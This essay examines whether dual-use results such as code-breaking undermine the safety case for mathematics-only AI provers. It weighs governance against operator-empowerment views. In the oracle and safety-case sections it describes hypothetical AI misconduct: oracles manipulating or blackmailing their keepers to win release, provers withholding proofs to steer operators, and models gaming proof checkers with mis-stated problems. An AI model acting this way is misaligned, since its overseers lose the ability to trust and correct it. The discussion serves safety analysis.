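# Whether dual-use mathematical output refutes the safety case for mathematics-only AI

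## What a mathematics-only AI is and why it is thought safe

A mathematics-only AI is a system that is trained on formal mathematics and used only to answer formal mathematical questions. It returns theorems, proofs and algorithms. Some writers on AI safety have proposed such systems as a comparatively safe form of advanced AI, arguing that a system trained only on mathematics has no reason to manipulate people or seize power.

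Correct mathematics can still do harm. The encryption that protects banking, messaging and software updates rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. If a system found an easy way to solve one of them, the people running it would be the first who could use it to read other people's secrets. People who think about AI safety disagree about whether this hazard refutes the claim that mathematics-only AI is safe, or is instead a question of what governments and companies should let people do with powerful tools.

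### From a formal statement to an accepted proof

In the proposed system, an operator writes a statement in a formal language, a notation strict enough for a computer to parse every symbol. The operator is the person, company or state that chooses the questions and receives the answers. The system searches for a proof and passes each candidate to a proof checker, a small, trusted program that accepts it if every step follows from the stated axioms. The system releases only the proofs that the checker accepts.

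Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with the length allowed, so the search can be enormous. Checking is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of MetaMath, a formal system with a checker that takes up 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Most importantly for safety, they also point out that a checker can validate a proof whatever the alignment of the system that wrote it. If the axioms are consistent, a false statement has no valid proof for even a very cunning system to find.

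A case from November 2026 shows the checking half of the design at full scale. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof came as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that can verify chains of mathematical logic. No human could read that much. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean announced that its checker had accepted the code. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* mentions a livestream that showed the check's progress. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Anyone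 with the files could repeat the check.

Claude is a general-purpose language model that has learned from a great deal of human writing, not a mathematics-only AI. But nobody had to trust Claude's character to accept the proof, and the proposal relies on this.

Designs differ in how much information they release, and the strictest releases a single bit. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a sealed system in which a checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, then discards the proof. This design is attractive because it leaves the system almost nothing to choose. The question determines the correct answer, and the system can only give that answer or fail to.

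An operator who gets only one bit per question can still obtain an object, such as a circuit design that meets a specification, by asking many questions. In the post's method, the operator asks whether a solution shorter than some number of bits exists, then whether one exists that begins with a given string, and so on until the answers spell out the whole design. A "no" is generally harder to confirm than a "yes", which a single example can prove. For "no" answers, the post uses interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks an untrusted prover partly random questions over many rounds until it is almost certain of the result. A looser design releases the accepted proofs. Mathematicians would prefer this because they want to learn from the proofs, but it gives the system more freedom, since a theorem usually has many valid proofs and the system chooses which one people see.

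### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of work on "oracle" AI, meaning a system that answers questions and does not otherwise act in the world. *Oracle AI*, a LessWrong reference entry, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable difficulties.

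*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes the main difficulty, which is that even a perfectly contained machine can affect the world through its answers. It might manipulate, bribe or blackmail its readers, or choose replies whose distant effects lead to its release. The paper offers two remedies. One is an oracle that its keepers are sure to shut down before anyone reads the answer, so that it has no motive to choose an answer for its effects. The other is an oracle that can only pick from a short list of replies that people already believe to be harmless.

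A mathematical oracle is restricted in a similar way, though by a different method, since it can only give replies that a checker has found correct. But a correct reply can still be harmful. The dangerous schemes described in the oracle literature all start with a machine that has a goal. A person misusing an honest answer is a separate problem, which even perfect containment does not prevent.

Sarma and Hay took up the mathematical version in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017). They studied "math oracles" because they thought consumer question-answering systems were too messy for rigorous safety analysis. They worried about errors in existing software. For example, a typical computer algebra system gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1). This is correct except when n = −1, where the formula divides by zero and the correct answer is the natural logarithm of x.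 The error is harmless if a student notices it, but if it went unnoticed early in a long computation by a very capable machine, it could cause an accident or an adversary could exploit it. Sarma and Hay wanted to combine computer algebra with theorem provers, which build every result up from axioms, and to develop proof checkers for the combination.

A second source of the safety case is the idea that an AI is safer if it knows nothing about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant asked safety researchers to put more effort into such systems. Evan Hubinger proposed one, which he called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The plan is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and to use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it never thinks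 about anything else. STEM AI is broader than mathematics-only AI. Hubinger's examples include protein folding and nanotechnology, where, unlike in mathematics, no 300-line program can certify that an answer is right.

Meanwhile, the provers became good. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides the history into an early period of rule-based programs, a middle period in which mathematicians wrote formal proofs with software assistance, notably for the Four Colour Theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and the present period of language models and reinforcement learning. Tegmark and Omohundro report that, early in the present period, an OpenAI model proved 56.5% of a collection of MetaMath theorems by itself in 2020, and a group at Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. There is now a market for provers. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the start-up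 Axiom, which pairs ordinary mathematical papers with machine-checked proofs from its own prover, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

### The safety case in five steps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways, and a proper one has to cover a good deal more than the intentions of the machine. Supporters of mathematics-only AI have mostly left theirs informal. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

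1. The system has no model of people or of itself.
2. It has no goals in the world.
3. A proof checker tests its outputs, so it cannot mislead.
4. Therefore it will not seize power.
5. Therefore it is safe to build and run.

The best argument for the value of the first premise comes from Kumar and Garrabrant. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to its reviewers. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about the reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what they like, their approval is weaker evidence, because the AI may have produced a design that pleases them but doesn't work. Kumar and Garrabrant add that mistakes in building the AI matter less when it is ignorant of people, since hiding, deceiving and manipulating all draw on knowledge of the victim. In their words, "Human modelling is very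 close to human manipulation in design space."

It is less clear whether anyone can build such a system. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. The language models behind much recent progress in theorem proving were trained on human text, which contains a great deal of information about people. A prover trained from scratch on formal mathematics would come closer to the first premise, but it would have to compete with those models.

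Hubinger himself doubted the second premise. He thought that, in the limit of capability, the best STEM AIs would likely have goals that conflict with those of humans, because some aims, such as acquiring resources, help with nearly any task. He hoped that a model which never considers anything outside its sandbox would avoid this, and that without models of humans it would be less prone to become an agent itself. He also pointed out that a model limited to thinking about permitted subjects might still create another model that thinks about forbidden ones.

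The checker in the third premise is software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel flaw that would have let a malicious program pass off a proof of any statement, even a false one. Verification can also fail in a more ordinary way, without any flaw in the checker. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes language models that rewrite a problem into something easier to prove without showing that the two problems are equivalent, so the checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that any verification mechanism is likely to have vulnerabilities, especially if humans see the outputs, and that people have no idea how to formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI. The limits on what can be formally verified count against the usefulness of a mathematics-only AI more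 than against its safety. Vulnerabilities in the verification mechanism do affect safety, though less for a system that outputs one bit than for one that publishes long proofs.

A sound checker does not secure the fourth step by itself, because a system that cannot pass off a false proof can still withhold a valid one. The LessWrong post on pivotal acts raises the concern that a sealed prover with goals of its own might withhold proofs to steer its operators towards other questions and eventually towards a plan that suits it. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. The concern arises only if the system has goals, so the second premise, if it holds, removes it.

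Each of the first four steps can be challenged, and anyone deciding whether to build such a system would have to address those challenges. In the dispute about dual-use results, which are correct results that serve both protective and harmful ends, the first four steps are granted for the sake of argument. The machine is assumed to be ignorant of people, free of ambition, perfectly checked and no threat to anyone by its own actions. The remaining question is whether the fifth step follows from the fourth, that is, whether a system that will not seize power is therefore safe to build and run.

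The conclusion that a mathematics-only AI is safe follows if the only serious danger is that the machine will seize power, but that extra assumption needs a defence. A system is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator wants anything good. A prover that faithfully works out a bank's secret key for a thief is aligned with the thief. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a system that works as intended. On one view, the bank's loss is misuse and does not undermine the safety case for the machine. On another, a machine that gives its operators that much power is unsafe to run, however well it behaves.

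The amount of power therefore matters, and the literature has terms for the extreme cases. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals. A pivotal act is a single use of AI that would greatly and lastingly improve humanity's prospects, for example by ending the risk from dangerous AI projects. Both were first raised in discussions of mathematical and scientific AI as things to hope for. Hubinger suggested that STEM AI might yield technology valuable enough to confer a decisive strategic advantage, which its holders could then use to align more capable systems. He did not ask in that passage who the holders would be, but he did warn that the technology might make advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

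The LessWrong post is more specific. It lists finding software vulnerabilities and cracking cryptographic systems among the things a sealed prover could "pretty clearly" do. It rates these as extremely useful for acquiring capital and power, but probably not enough for a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long made a similar complaint about theorem-proving AI, that it may be safe but it is unclear what it would be good for. For judging whether the prover is safe, though, code-breaking is surely the most relevant item on the list.

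Kumar and Garrabrant came close to the present dispute in 2019. They imagined that someone had solved theorem proving, and wrote that giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values "does not obviously produce a future where those values are realised." They presented this as a difficulty in putting such systems to good use, but it can also serve as an objection to the step from the fourth line of the safety case to the fifth.

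### Public-key cryptography and RSA

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key beforehand, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, lets strangers agree on secrets or verify each other's signatures over a channel on which anyone may be listening. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which they keep secret and which is needed to decrypt it. The user can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers use such signatures to tell a bank's website from an impostor's, and phones use them to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. Someone who could compute private keys from public ones could read the messages and forge the signatures.

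RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, is the best-known scheme. The user picks two prime numbers p and q and multiplies them to get n. The user then picks a number e and finds a number d such that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p−1)(q−1). The public key is n together with e, and the private key is d. To encrypt a message m (a number smaller than n), the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder on division by n. The receiver raises that remainder to the power d and again takes the remainder on division by n, which is m. For example, if p = 5 and q = 11, then n = 55, and e = 3 and d = 27 work because 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1. The message 7 becomes 7³ = 343, which leaves remainder 13 on division by 55, and 13²⁷ leaves remainder 7. Finding d is easy for someone who knows p and q, but an outsider has to recover them from n. This is trivial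 for 55, but in practice n often has 617 digits. A computer can multiply two primes to get a number of that size in an instant, but recovering the primes from it is hard. Engineers adopted RSA because mathematicians had looked for a fast way to do this and had not found one, though they had not proved that none exists.

Cryptanalysis is the search for mathematical weaknesses in schemes like this. In the most famous result so far, Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer would factor such numbers quickly. Cryptographers responded with post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. These methods rely on different mathematical problems, which people also believe are hard but have not proved to be.

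There is an uncomfortable fit between RSA and the design of a mathematics-only AI. The design exploits the gap between finding and checking: the machine does the hard search and a simple program confirms the result. RSA exploits the same gap, since anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication. A machine that excels at finding what is easy to check is working on exactly the kind of problem that protects the keys. The general question, whether every problem with easily checked solutions also has an easy method of finding them, goes by the name P versus NP, and Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* notes that a proof might compromise most current cryptographic systems. (It would have to be a proof that the answer is yes, and it would have to come with a method fast enough to use.)

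The strictest version of the box would not help either. Suppose an operator asks the sealed prover whether a 617-digit number n has a factor between 2 and some number k. The proof is the factor itself if there is one, and the complete factorisation of n if there isn't. The checker confirms the answer, destroys the proof and releases a single bit. The operator then halves the range and asks again. If the prover can factor n, about a thousand such answers give the operator the smaller prime, and with it the private key.

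## The view that harmful uses of correct proofs are a governance problem

A thief could recover a bank's private key by asking a sealed prover roughly a thousand questions about whole numbers and getting correct answers to all of them. People who regard such harm as a governance problem blame the thief for the crime, look to laws and access rules for the remedy, and see no reason to change the safety case for the prover.

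One participant in an online discussion took this view almost in passing. He asked how an AI that proves formal statements could be dangerous, and offered four answers. The AI might exploit bugs in the proof checker instead of solving the problem. People might use it for something dangerous, such as breaking cryptography. It might somehow learn about the outside world and shape its answers to get something from it, such as more computing power or easier questions. Or it might be harmless as described but become dangerous after a small change to its design.

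He counted code-breaking as a danger but not as "unfriendliness", a term some AI safety writers use when an AI's goals conflict with human ones. He thought exploiting checker bugs probably wasn't unfriendly either. The only clear case on his list was therefore an AI that manipulates the world for its own ends, and he pointed out that an AI that doesn't need non-mathematical training data would be less likely to do this.

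Other participants looked for dangers he had missed. One suggested that the AI might take over the world to get enough computing power for a hard problem, but that would require the AI to learn about the outside world and act on it. Another imagined questions about fundamental physics whose answers make superweapons easy to build, after which everyone dies. This resembles code-breaking if somebody asks the questions in order to build the weapons, but less so if the physicists only wanted to understand dark matter. Someone also suggested that machines might produce useful proofs faster than people could check them, and another participant replied that this seemed very mild next to the risks from other AI models.

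The list classifies dangers by whose aims cause them. It is a sensible first attempt, but it includes no argument for why a safety case should cover only the dangers caused by the machine's aims.

### What Christiano's definition leaves out

A well-known definition of alignment seems to supply the reason. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned if they were trying to get what that person wanted. Alignment in this sense concerns motives, so learning more about the world makes an assistant better but not more aligned.

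This definition of alignment does not restrict what the operator may want. Supporters of the governance view can therefore say that an AI that breaks codes on request is not misaligned, and that such code-breaking does not refute a safety case based on the AI's motives.

Christiano did not say this himself, and his post does not discuss misuse. He preferred a narrow definition because broader ones include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need "totally different techniques". The broader definitions he had in mind would also require the AI to be right about what its operator wants, so the problems he set aside were the AI's own mistakes, including moral and psychological ones. Anyone who sets aside the operator's crimes for the same two reasons has to show that those reasons apply to crimes too.

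Christiano also thought that some problems outside alignment were serious. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), by which time he was calling the property "intent alignment", he said that AI brings many risks that are not alignment risks. Of these, he was most scared that humanity's long effort to work out what it wants might go wrong once machines do much of the thinking.

The definition also may not apply to a mathematics-only AI. Christiano notes that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the assistant is aligned. He was thinking of systems with very low capabilities, but a prover with no model of people is in the same position however good it is at mathematics. Strictly, then, it may be neither aligned nor misaligned with the thief, just as a pocket calculator is neither. If anything, this supports the governance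 view, since only the people involved have motives.

### The cause is a human choice

Suppose a security auditor and a thief both ask a machine whether a certain 617-digit number has a factor below some bound. They type the same formal statement and get the same one-bit answer, which the auditor uses to warn a bank and the thief uses to rob it. Since the machine did the same thing both times, the difference in outcome must come from the person.

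Suppose instead that the thief stays the same and the machine's motives change. If the checker is sound, a benevolent prover and an indifferent one would return the same bit, unless one of them withheld the proof. This is a stronger reason to blame the operator than we have when the accomplice is human, because a better person might have given different advice.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that the causes of bad outcomes can be separated so neatly. She imagines Bob, whose business will thrive if he buys an AI system that plans strategy and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if everyone buys one, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on a host of thriving 21st-century businesses. Grace asks whether this is misuse, because Bob chose it knowingly; misalignment,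 because the outcome satisfied the machines' own strange values; or an accident, because the legislators who left the decision to Bob may have blundered. She concludes that outcomes come from an interplay of choices, and that it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values.

Her example depends on the AI having values, since she says the bad outcome required both a misuser, Bob, and a misaligned AI. The first four steps of the safety case rule out the misaligned AI, because they describe a prover with no goals in the world. So the governance view has a good reply on this point.

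But Grace's remark about the legislators still applies. Somebody built the prover, somebody sold access to it, and somebody decided that no licence was necessary. If the thief is one of several people whose choices led to the robbery, so is the builder, and the builder's choice is the one the safety case was meant to guide. A builder can't conclude that a system is safe to build because other people will be to blame for its misuse. Pharmacists lock up morphine because people may misuse it, even though the drug itself has no intentions.

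### The remedy is different

On this argument, a machine with the wrong goals and a thief who exploits a correct proof are problems for different professions, and there is little to gain from giving them one name. The machine's developers need to train it differently or find a way to inspect and contain it, and making theft illegal won't help them. Making the prover more honest won't stop the thief, because it is already perfectly honest. Preventing the theft takes laws, limits on who may use the system, and a way of warning those who can repair a weakness before the public hears about it.

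Events at the end of 2026 offer some support for this view, because the response to a dangerous discovery did not require anyone to change a model's goals. In a joint statement that December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency then urged the owners and operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

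The most confident statement of this position is *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026). She supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing down discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open research and determined attack, and that people should trust a scheme because it has survived scrutiny, not because nobody has attacked it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. If she is right, a machine that finds weaknesses benefits the public, so long as its operators tell the right people. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which is a reason to read her optimism about the future of encryption with some care, but doesn't affect whether her argument is sound.

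Still, the companies' own list of measures makes this division of labour less clear. They said they were also strengthening the safeguards on their models, both commercial and in-house, so that nobody could use them to devise new attacks on common encryption schemes. They didn't say how, but a developer can train a model to decline certain requests or put a separate filter in front of it. If the companies are relying on training, even in part, then they are treating misuse with a method that is also used against misalignment.

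A defender of the governance view can reply that a refusal is just an access rule that a machine enforces. People still have to decide which requests to forbid and which customers to exempt, however much the machine is trained. This seems right, but it means that "governance" now includes some changes to how the machine behaves, which makes the contrast between governing people and training machines much weaker.

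On this view, laws and access rules have to do more to prevent misuse of a mathematics-only AI than of a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model can sometimes detect from a conversation that its user is planning a theft. A prover that knows nothing about people can't, because it has no way to distinguish a number taken from a cryptographic key from one in a homework exercise. The ignorance that makes it unlikely to manipulate anyone also leaves it unable to identify who is asking. Its operators could still block some statements with a filter, but the prover itself would not help.

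Even if the remedies were entirely separate, it would follow only that different people should work on them. The system could still be unsafe to run before the laws and access rules exist.

### Human mathematicians do the same

Peter Shor's factoring algorithm could let anyone with a large quantum computer break most of the internet's encryption, but nobody called Shor misaligned. Mathematicians have since broken some of the replacements designed to resist quantum computers. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts the case of SIKE, one such scheme, which had passed early tests by the US standards institute, NIST. In 2022 researchers found an attack on it that took an hour on an ordinary PC. In August 2026 other researchers published an attack on McEliece, a post-quantum scheme that had survived almost fifty years of scrutiny. Their preliminary estimates put the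 computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds, and they acknowledged that AI had helped with the proof.

The argument from these cases is that, to be consistent, if we don't hold a theorem against the character of the person who proves it, we shouldn't hold it against a mathematics-only AI that proves the same theorem. The AI might even deserve more leniency because, unlike a mathematician, it can't see what a result is good for or be tempted to sell it.

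One objection is that the world could keep up with human cryptanalysts partly because there were so few of them, and machines could remove that limit. According to AI Frontiers, the main archive for cryptography papers received around 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a community of only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one area of post-quantum cryptography. Machines could put in far more hours than all of them together and follow up every tedious lead. New algorithms, meanwhile, have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into use, according to NIST.

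The precedents also posed unusually little immediate danger. Shor's algorithm needed a machine that did not exist in 1994, so defenders had decades to prepare. SIKE was still a candidate for standardization when it failed, and the testing was meant to find such failures. In contrast, the US agencies said in December 2026 that the companies' discoveries affected some systems "currently in use", although they did not see an immediate and widespread threat.

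A difference in what mathematicians and provers can do with their results may matter even more. A mathematician who finds a way to break a widely used code can publish it, as Shor did, refuse to hand it over, or resign and tell a newspaper. A prover has none of these options, and its result goes to whoever asked the question. Its closest human counterpart is therefore a mathematician sworn to secrecy inside an intelligence agency. AI Frontiers observes that agencies which find a broken algorithm have tended to keep the knowledge to themselves. People don't call such mathematicians misaligned either, but they do argue about how much power the agencies should have.

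Supporters of the governance view can accept nearly all of this. A million new human cryptanalysts working in secret for one employer would also be alarming, and the natural response would be to regulate the employer. On this view, more cryptanalysts require more governance, whether they are humans or AIs. This is a fair answer to the charge that the prover is misaligned, but it gives less support to the claim that the prover is safe. Governments vet the people who work on secret codes and restrict what they may take home, even when those people have good character.

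### A general-purpose AI would do the same and more

The most persuasive argument for the governance view is that the prover is safer than what people would otherwise build. A company that wants new mathematics from an AI can use a general-purpose system, which would give its operators the same dangerous theorems and might also try to seize power. According to the first four steps of the safety case, the prover will not try to seize power. Since it also adds no new danger, anyone choosing between the two should choose the prover.

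There is now good evidence that general-purpose systems can do this kind of work. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) tests five language models on a new benchmark of 191 tasks, drawn mostly from four NIST competitions to choose new standards. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical breaks. Published attacks on such schemes may have been in their training data, which could partly explain this result. But each model also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. The models also produced new results, including a key-recovery attack on an encryption scheme called SpoC. One of the five, GLM-5.2, has open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it.

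The companies' own discoveries also support this view. In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security but still takes exponential time, and nobody had deployed HAWK. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that its later results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, came from unreleased Claude models. Claude is a general-purpose system, so a ban on mathematics-only AI would not have prevented any of these results.

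Christiano guessed in his interview with Filan that failure to align AI, the danger that the prover avoids, makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Other people give very different figures, but even a much smaller one would be a large harm to weigh against the drawbacks of restricting AI to mathematics.

The best objection is that the mathematics-only prover and the general-purpose system would be used differently. People who believe that a system is safe may build it sooner, sell it more widely and guard it less. The danger from dual-use theorems would then be greater with the prover, so it would no longer be true that the general-purpose system poses the same danger plus another.

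The number of operators affects whether a prover is safer than a general-purpose system. Suppose n operators run a general-purpose system, each with a yearly chance m of using it for a serious codebreaking attack that does damage D. Suppose the system also has a yearly chance t of seizing power, which would do damage C. The expected yearly damage is nmD + tC. If the same n operators ran a prover instead, the expected damage would be nmD, which is less. But if the prover's reputation for safety raises the number of operators to N, the expected damage becomes NmD, and the prover is the better choice only if (N − n)mD is less than tC. Weaker guarding of the prover would also raise m, increasing its expected damage further.

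Suppose, for illustration, that n is 5, N is 500 and m is 1%. The general-purpose system then leads to an average of one serious code-break every twenty years, and the prover leads to five a year. The argument may survive this difference. If a takeover would be a million times as bad as a code-break, and the general-purpose system has a one in a thousand chance of causing one each year, the prover is still much safer, because the extra code-breaks add about 5D of expected harm a year and the takeover risk adds 1,000D.

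So the objection succeeds only if takeover is very unlikely or a single misuse could be enormously damaging. A stolen bank key is far less harmful than human extinction, but a result that let one government read everyone else's secrets, or let one company prevail over all its rivals, might be close enough to change the answer. These cases give force to the argument that power passing to operators is itself a safety problem.

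A more ordinary worry is that someone will steal a result or the system itself. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that any code-breaking algorithms the AI companies discover could be stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they already regarded those models as dangerous. A start-up is unlikely to spend as much to protect a product that it advertises as harmless.

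Defenders of the governance view can reply that nothing about a mathematics-only AI forces its owners to be careless. The carelessness comes from what people infer from the word "safe", which better information could correct, and a regulator could require owners to guard the AI as closely as a general-purpose system. With equal care, the original comparison holds again. Wide access may also help defenders, who can use provers to find weaknesses before thieves do, as Goldwasser would expect. The reply works, but it makes the prover's advantage depend partly on careful guarding.

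The comparison also assumes that somebody builds the prover *instead of* a general-purpose system, because otherwise the prover doesn't remove the risk of takeover. AI companies have already built general-purpose systems and show no sign of giving them up for provers. A prover built alongside them leaves tC unchanged and adds some misuse, though perhaps very little given what a downloadable model can already do. The right comparison would then be with not building the prover, and building it would not reduce the risk of takeover.

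### Whether the separation is a discovery

If alignment means trying to do what the operator wants, then an operator's misuse of an obedient system is not misalignment. This claim would be true even if the December 2026 discoveries had emptied every bank account in the world. No experiment could refute it, because it depends only on how "alignment" is defined.

Christiano also defines alignment, in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about research funding, as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A prover that works as readily for a thief as for an auditor does not obviously do that. The funding itself had a narrower purpose and excluded both short-term problems and risks that arise when AI interacts with other dangerous technologies, so most code-breaking would probably not have qualified. The same machine can thus meet one of Christiano's definitions and fail another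 without any change to how it works or what a thief can do with it, so calling it "aligned" doesn't settle whether it should be switched on.

Christiano expected his definition to correspond to some more precise concept that "cleaves reality at the joints", though he allowed that this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress. Whether misuse and misalignment occur separately in practice is an empirical question, which the arguments above partly answer. A thief could own a prover that has no goals, and a scrupulous company could run a general-purpose model that secretly works against it, so solving one problem would not solve the other. Some remedies apply to both problems, which makes the boundary less clear, but the problems are still distinct.

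This independence is the governance view's best insight, but it is an odd reason to leave misuse out of a safety case. If two dangers are independent, evidence that a system is free of one is not evidence that it is free of the other, just as showing that a bridge can withstand wind does not show that it can withstand floods.

There are good grounds for the governance view's claims that code-breaking is no evidence of bad motives in the machine, and that a prover is a better choice than a general-purpose system when it replaces one and its owners guard it equally well. But these claims don't establish that the prover is "safe to build and run", which also depends on its operators. A more careful claim would be that the prover is safe when laws and access rules can restrain its operators, and whether anything can restrain them depends on how much power the prover has given them.

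## The view that a system which empowers its operators is unsafe even when aligned

Laws and access rules work only on people weaker than the institutions that enforce them. A court can jail a thief who used a prover to rob a bank, but it would have a harder time with an official or a company that could read the judges' messages and forge the police's orders, especially if nobody knew they could. On a second view of dual-use mathematics, a system that gives its operators this kind of power is unsafe to run, even if it only answers their questions.

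### The argument in steps

Several writers have supplied parts of the argument. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. The system can find results that its operators' rivals cannot find.
2. Some of those results give great power to whoever holds them.
3. An aligned system delivers them to whoever asks.
4. The people who ask are not reliably benign, and others cannot reliably hold them to account.
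5. So better alignment makes the operators' power more dependable without making it safer.

Steps 1 and 3 need little defence. A company has no reason to pay for a prover that finds only what its competitors can already find, although step 1 would be false if a competitor had an equally good prover. Step 3 follows from what alignment means, and a mathematics-only AI could hardly behave differently, since it can't tell one person from another.

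Step 4 requires only that some of the people who control such a system will, at some time, abuse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the risk that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. They make no claim about how many people would try. In the scenarios they find most plausible, someone starts out wanting only a moderate amount of power, perhaps out of vanity or ideology, or because they believe the alternative is a catastrophe. They also suspect that many people would seize power only if they found themselves able to do it easily. Operators also change, because companies get new owners and governments lose elections. The two companies that found weaknesses in working cryptography in 2026 reported them to the US government, but their successors might not report similar findings.

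A little algebra makes step 5 clearer. Suppose the operators want a powerful result. Let p be the chance that the system delivers it, q the chance that they use it to dominate other people, H the harm if they do, and B the benefit if they don't. The expected harm is pqH and the expected benefit is p(1 − q)B. Better alignment raises p, which increases both, but it doesn't change q. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if q is less than B/(B + H). If H is 99 times B, for example, q has to be below 1%.

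Step 5 is right that better alignment doesn't reduce the danger from operators, but it doesn't follow that better alignment is bad on balance. A more dependable prover is an improvement if its operators look for weaknesses in order to repair them. With a general-purpose system, better alignment also lowers the chance that the system itself seizes power, which could easily matter more. The safety case for a mathematics-only AI assumes that this chance is already negligible, so lowering it further can't offset the extra power that better alignment gives operators.

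Davidson and colleagues say something close to step 5. They think AI-enabled coups are a risk whether or not people learn to align AI, because an AI could be aligned to one person instead of to the good of society. They add that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI systems that are obviously misaligned, since a would-be dictator needs reliable help. In *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report on the Alignment Forum, a commenter imagined someone telling AI systems to take over a country and then receiving the power from them, and remarked that alignment would seem to be working. The same commenter thought that such a person would probably also make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The worry about systems seizing power for themselves doesn't apply to a prover with no goals, but the worry about a person using AI to take power does.

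The argument depends most on step 2. Every government already contains officials who are not reliably benign, and people live with this because voters, courts, colleagues and newspapers can usually stop the worst of them. If a prover gave its operators only a little more power, these checks would still work, and step 4 would be a reason for ordinary regulation, as the governance view holds. Step 4 becomes hard to fix only when the results give operators enough power to escape the checks. A person who accepts every other step can therefore still reject the conclusion by denying that theorems would give operators that much power.

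### From AI in general to mathematics

Most writing about operators' power concerns systems that can do far more than mathematics. The best-known example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), whose chapter on oracles compares them with three other kinds of advanced AI: genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of broad, long-range goals; and tools, which are meant to work like ordinary software, without a will of their own. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, includes the point that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended. Bostrom thought an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and that the operator might have no legitimate claim to this power and might not use it for the common good.

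On this view, an oracle is not clearly safer than a genie or a sovereign, even though its keepers can confine it. Designers could in principle build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence and resists anyone who tries to change its aims. They can't do this with an oracle, because somebody has to choose its questions, and confining it leaves any action on its answers to the people outside.

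One of the reading group's members, the science and religion writer Clay Farris Naff, drew a stronger conclusion. He imagined a narcissistic, aggressive man in charge of an oracle and listed precedents from Henry VIII to Stalin. He thought that such people are far from rare, though institutions usually restrain them, and that a successful man put in charge of a superintelligence would probably become a dictator. Naff saw this as a reason to prefer an AI that could refuse a genocidal command over a "safe-seeming oracle". Another member suggested giving several people separate keys, as with a nuclear trigger, but asked how anyone would know that all the keyholders were honest.

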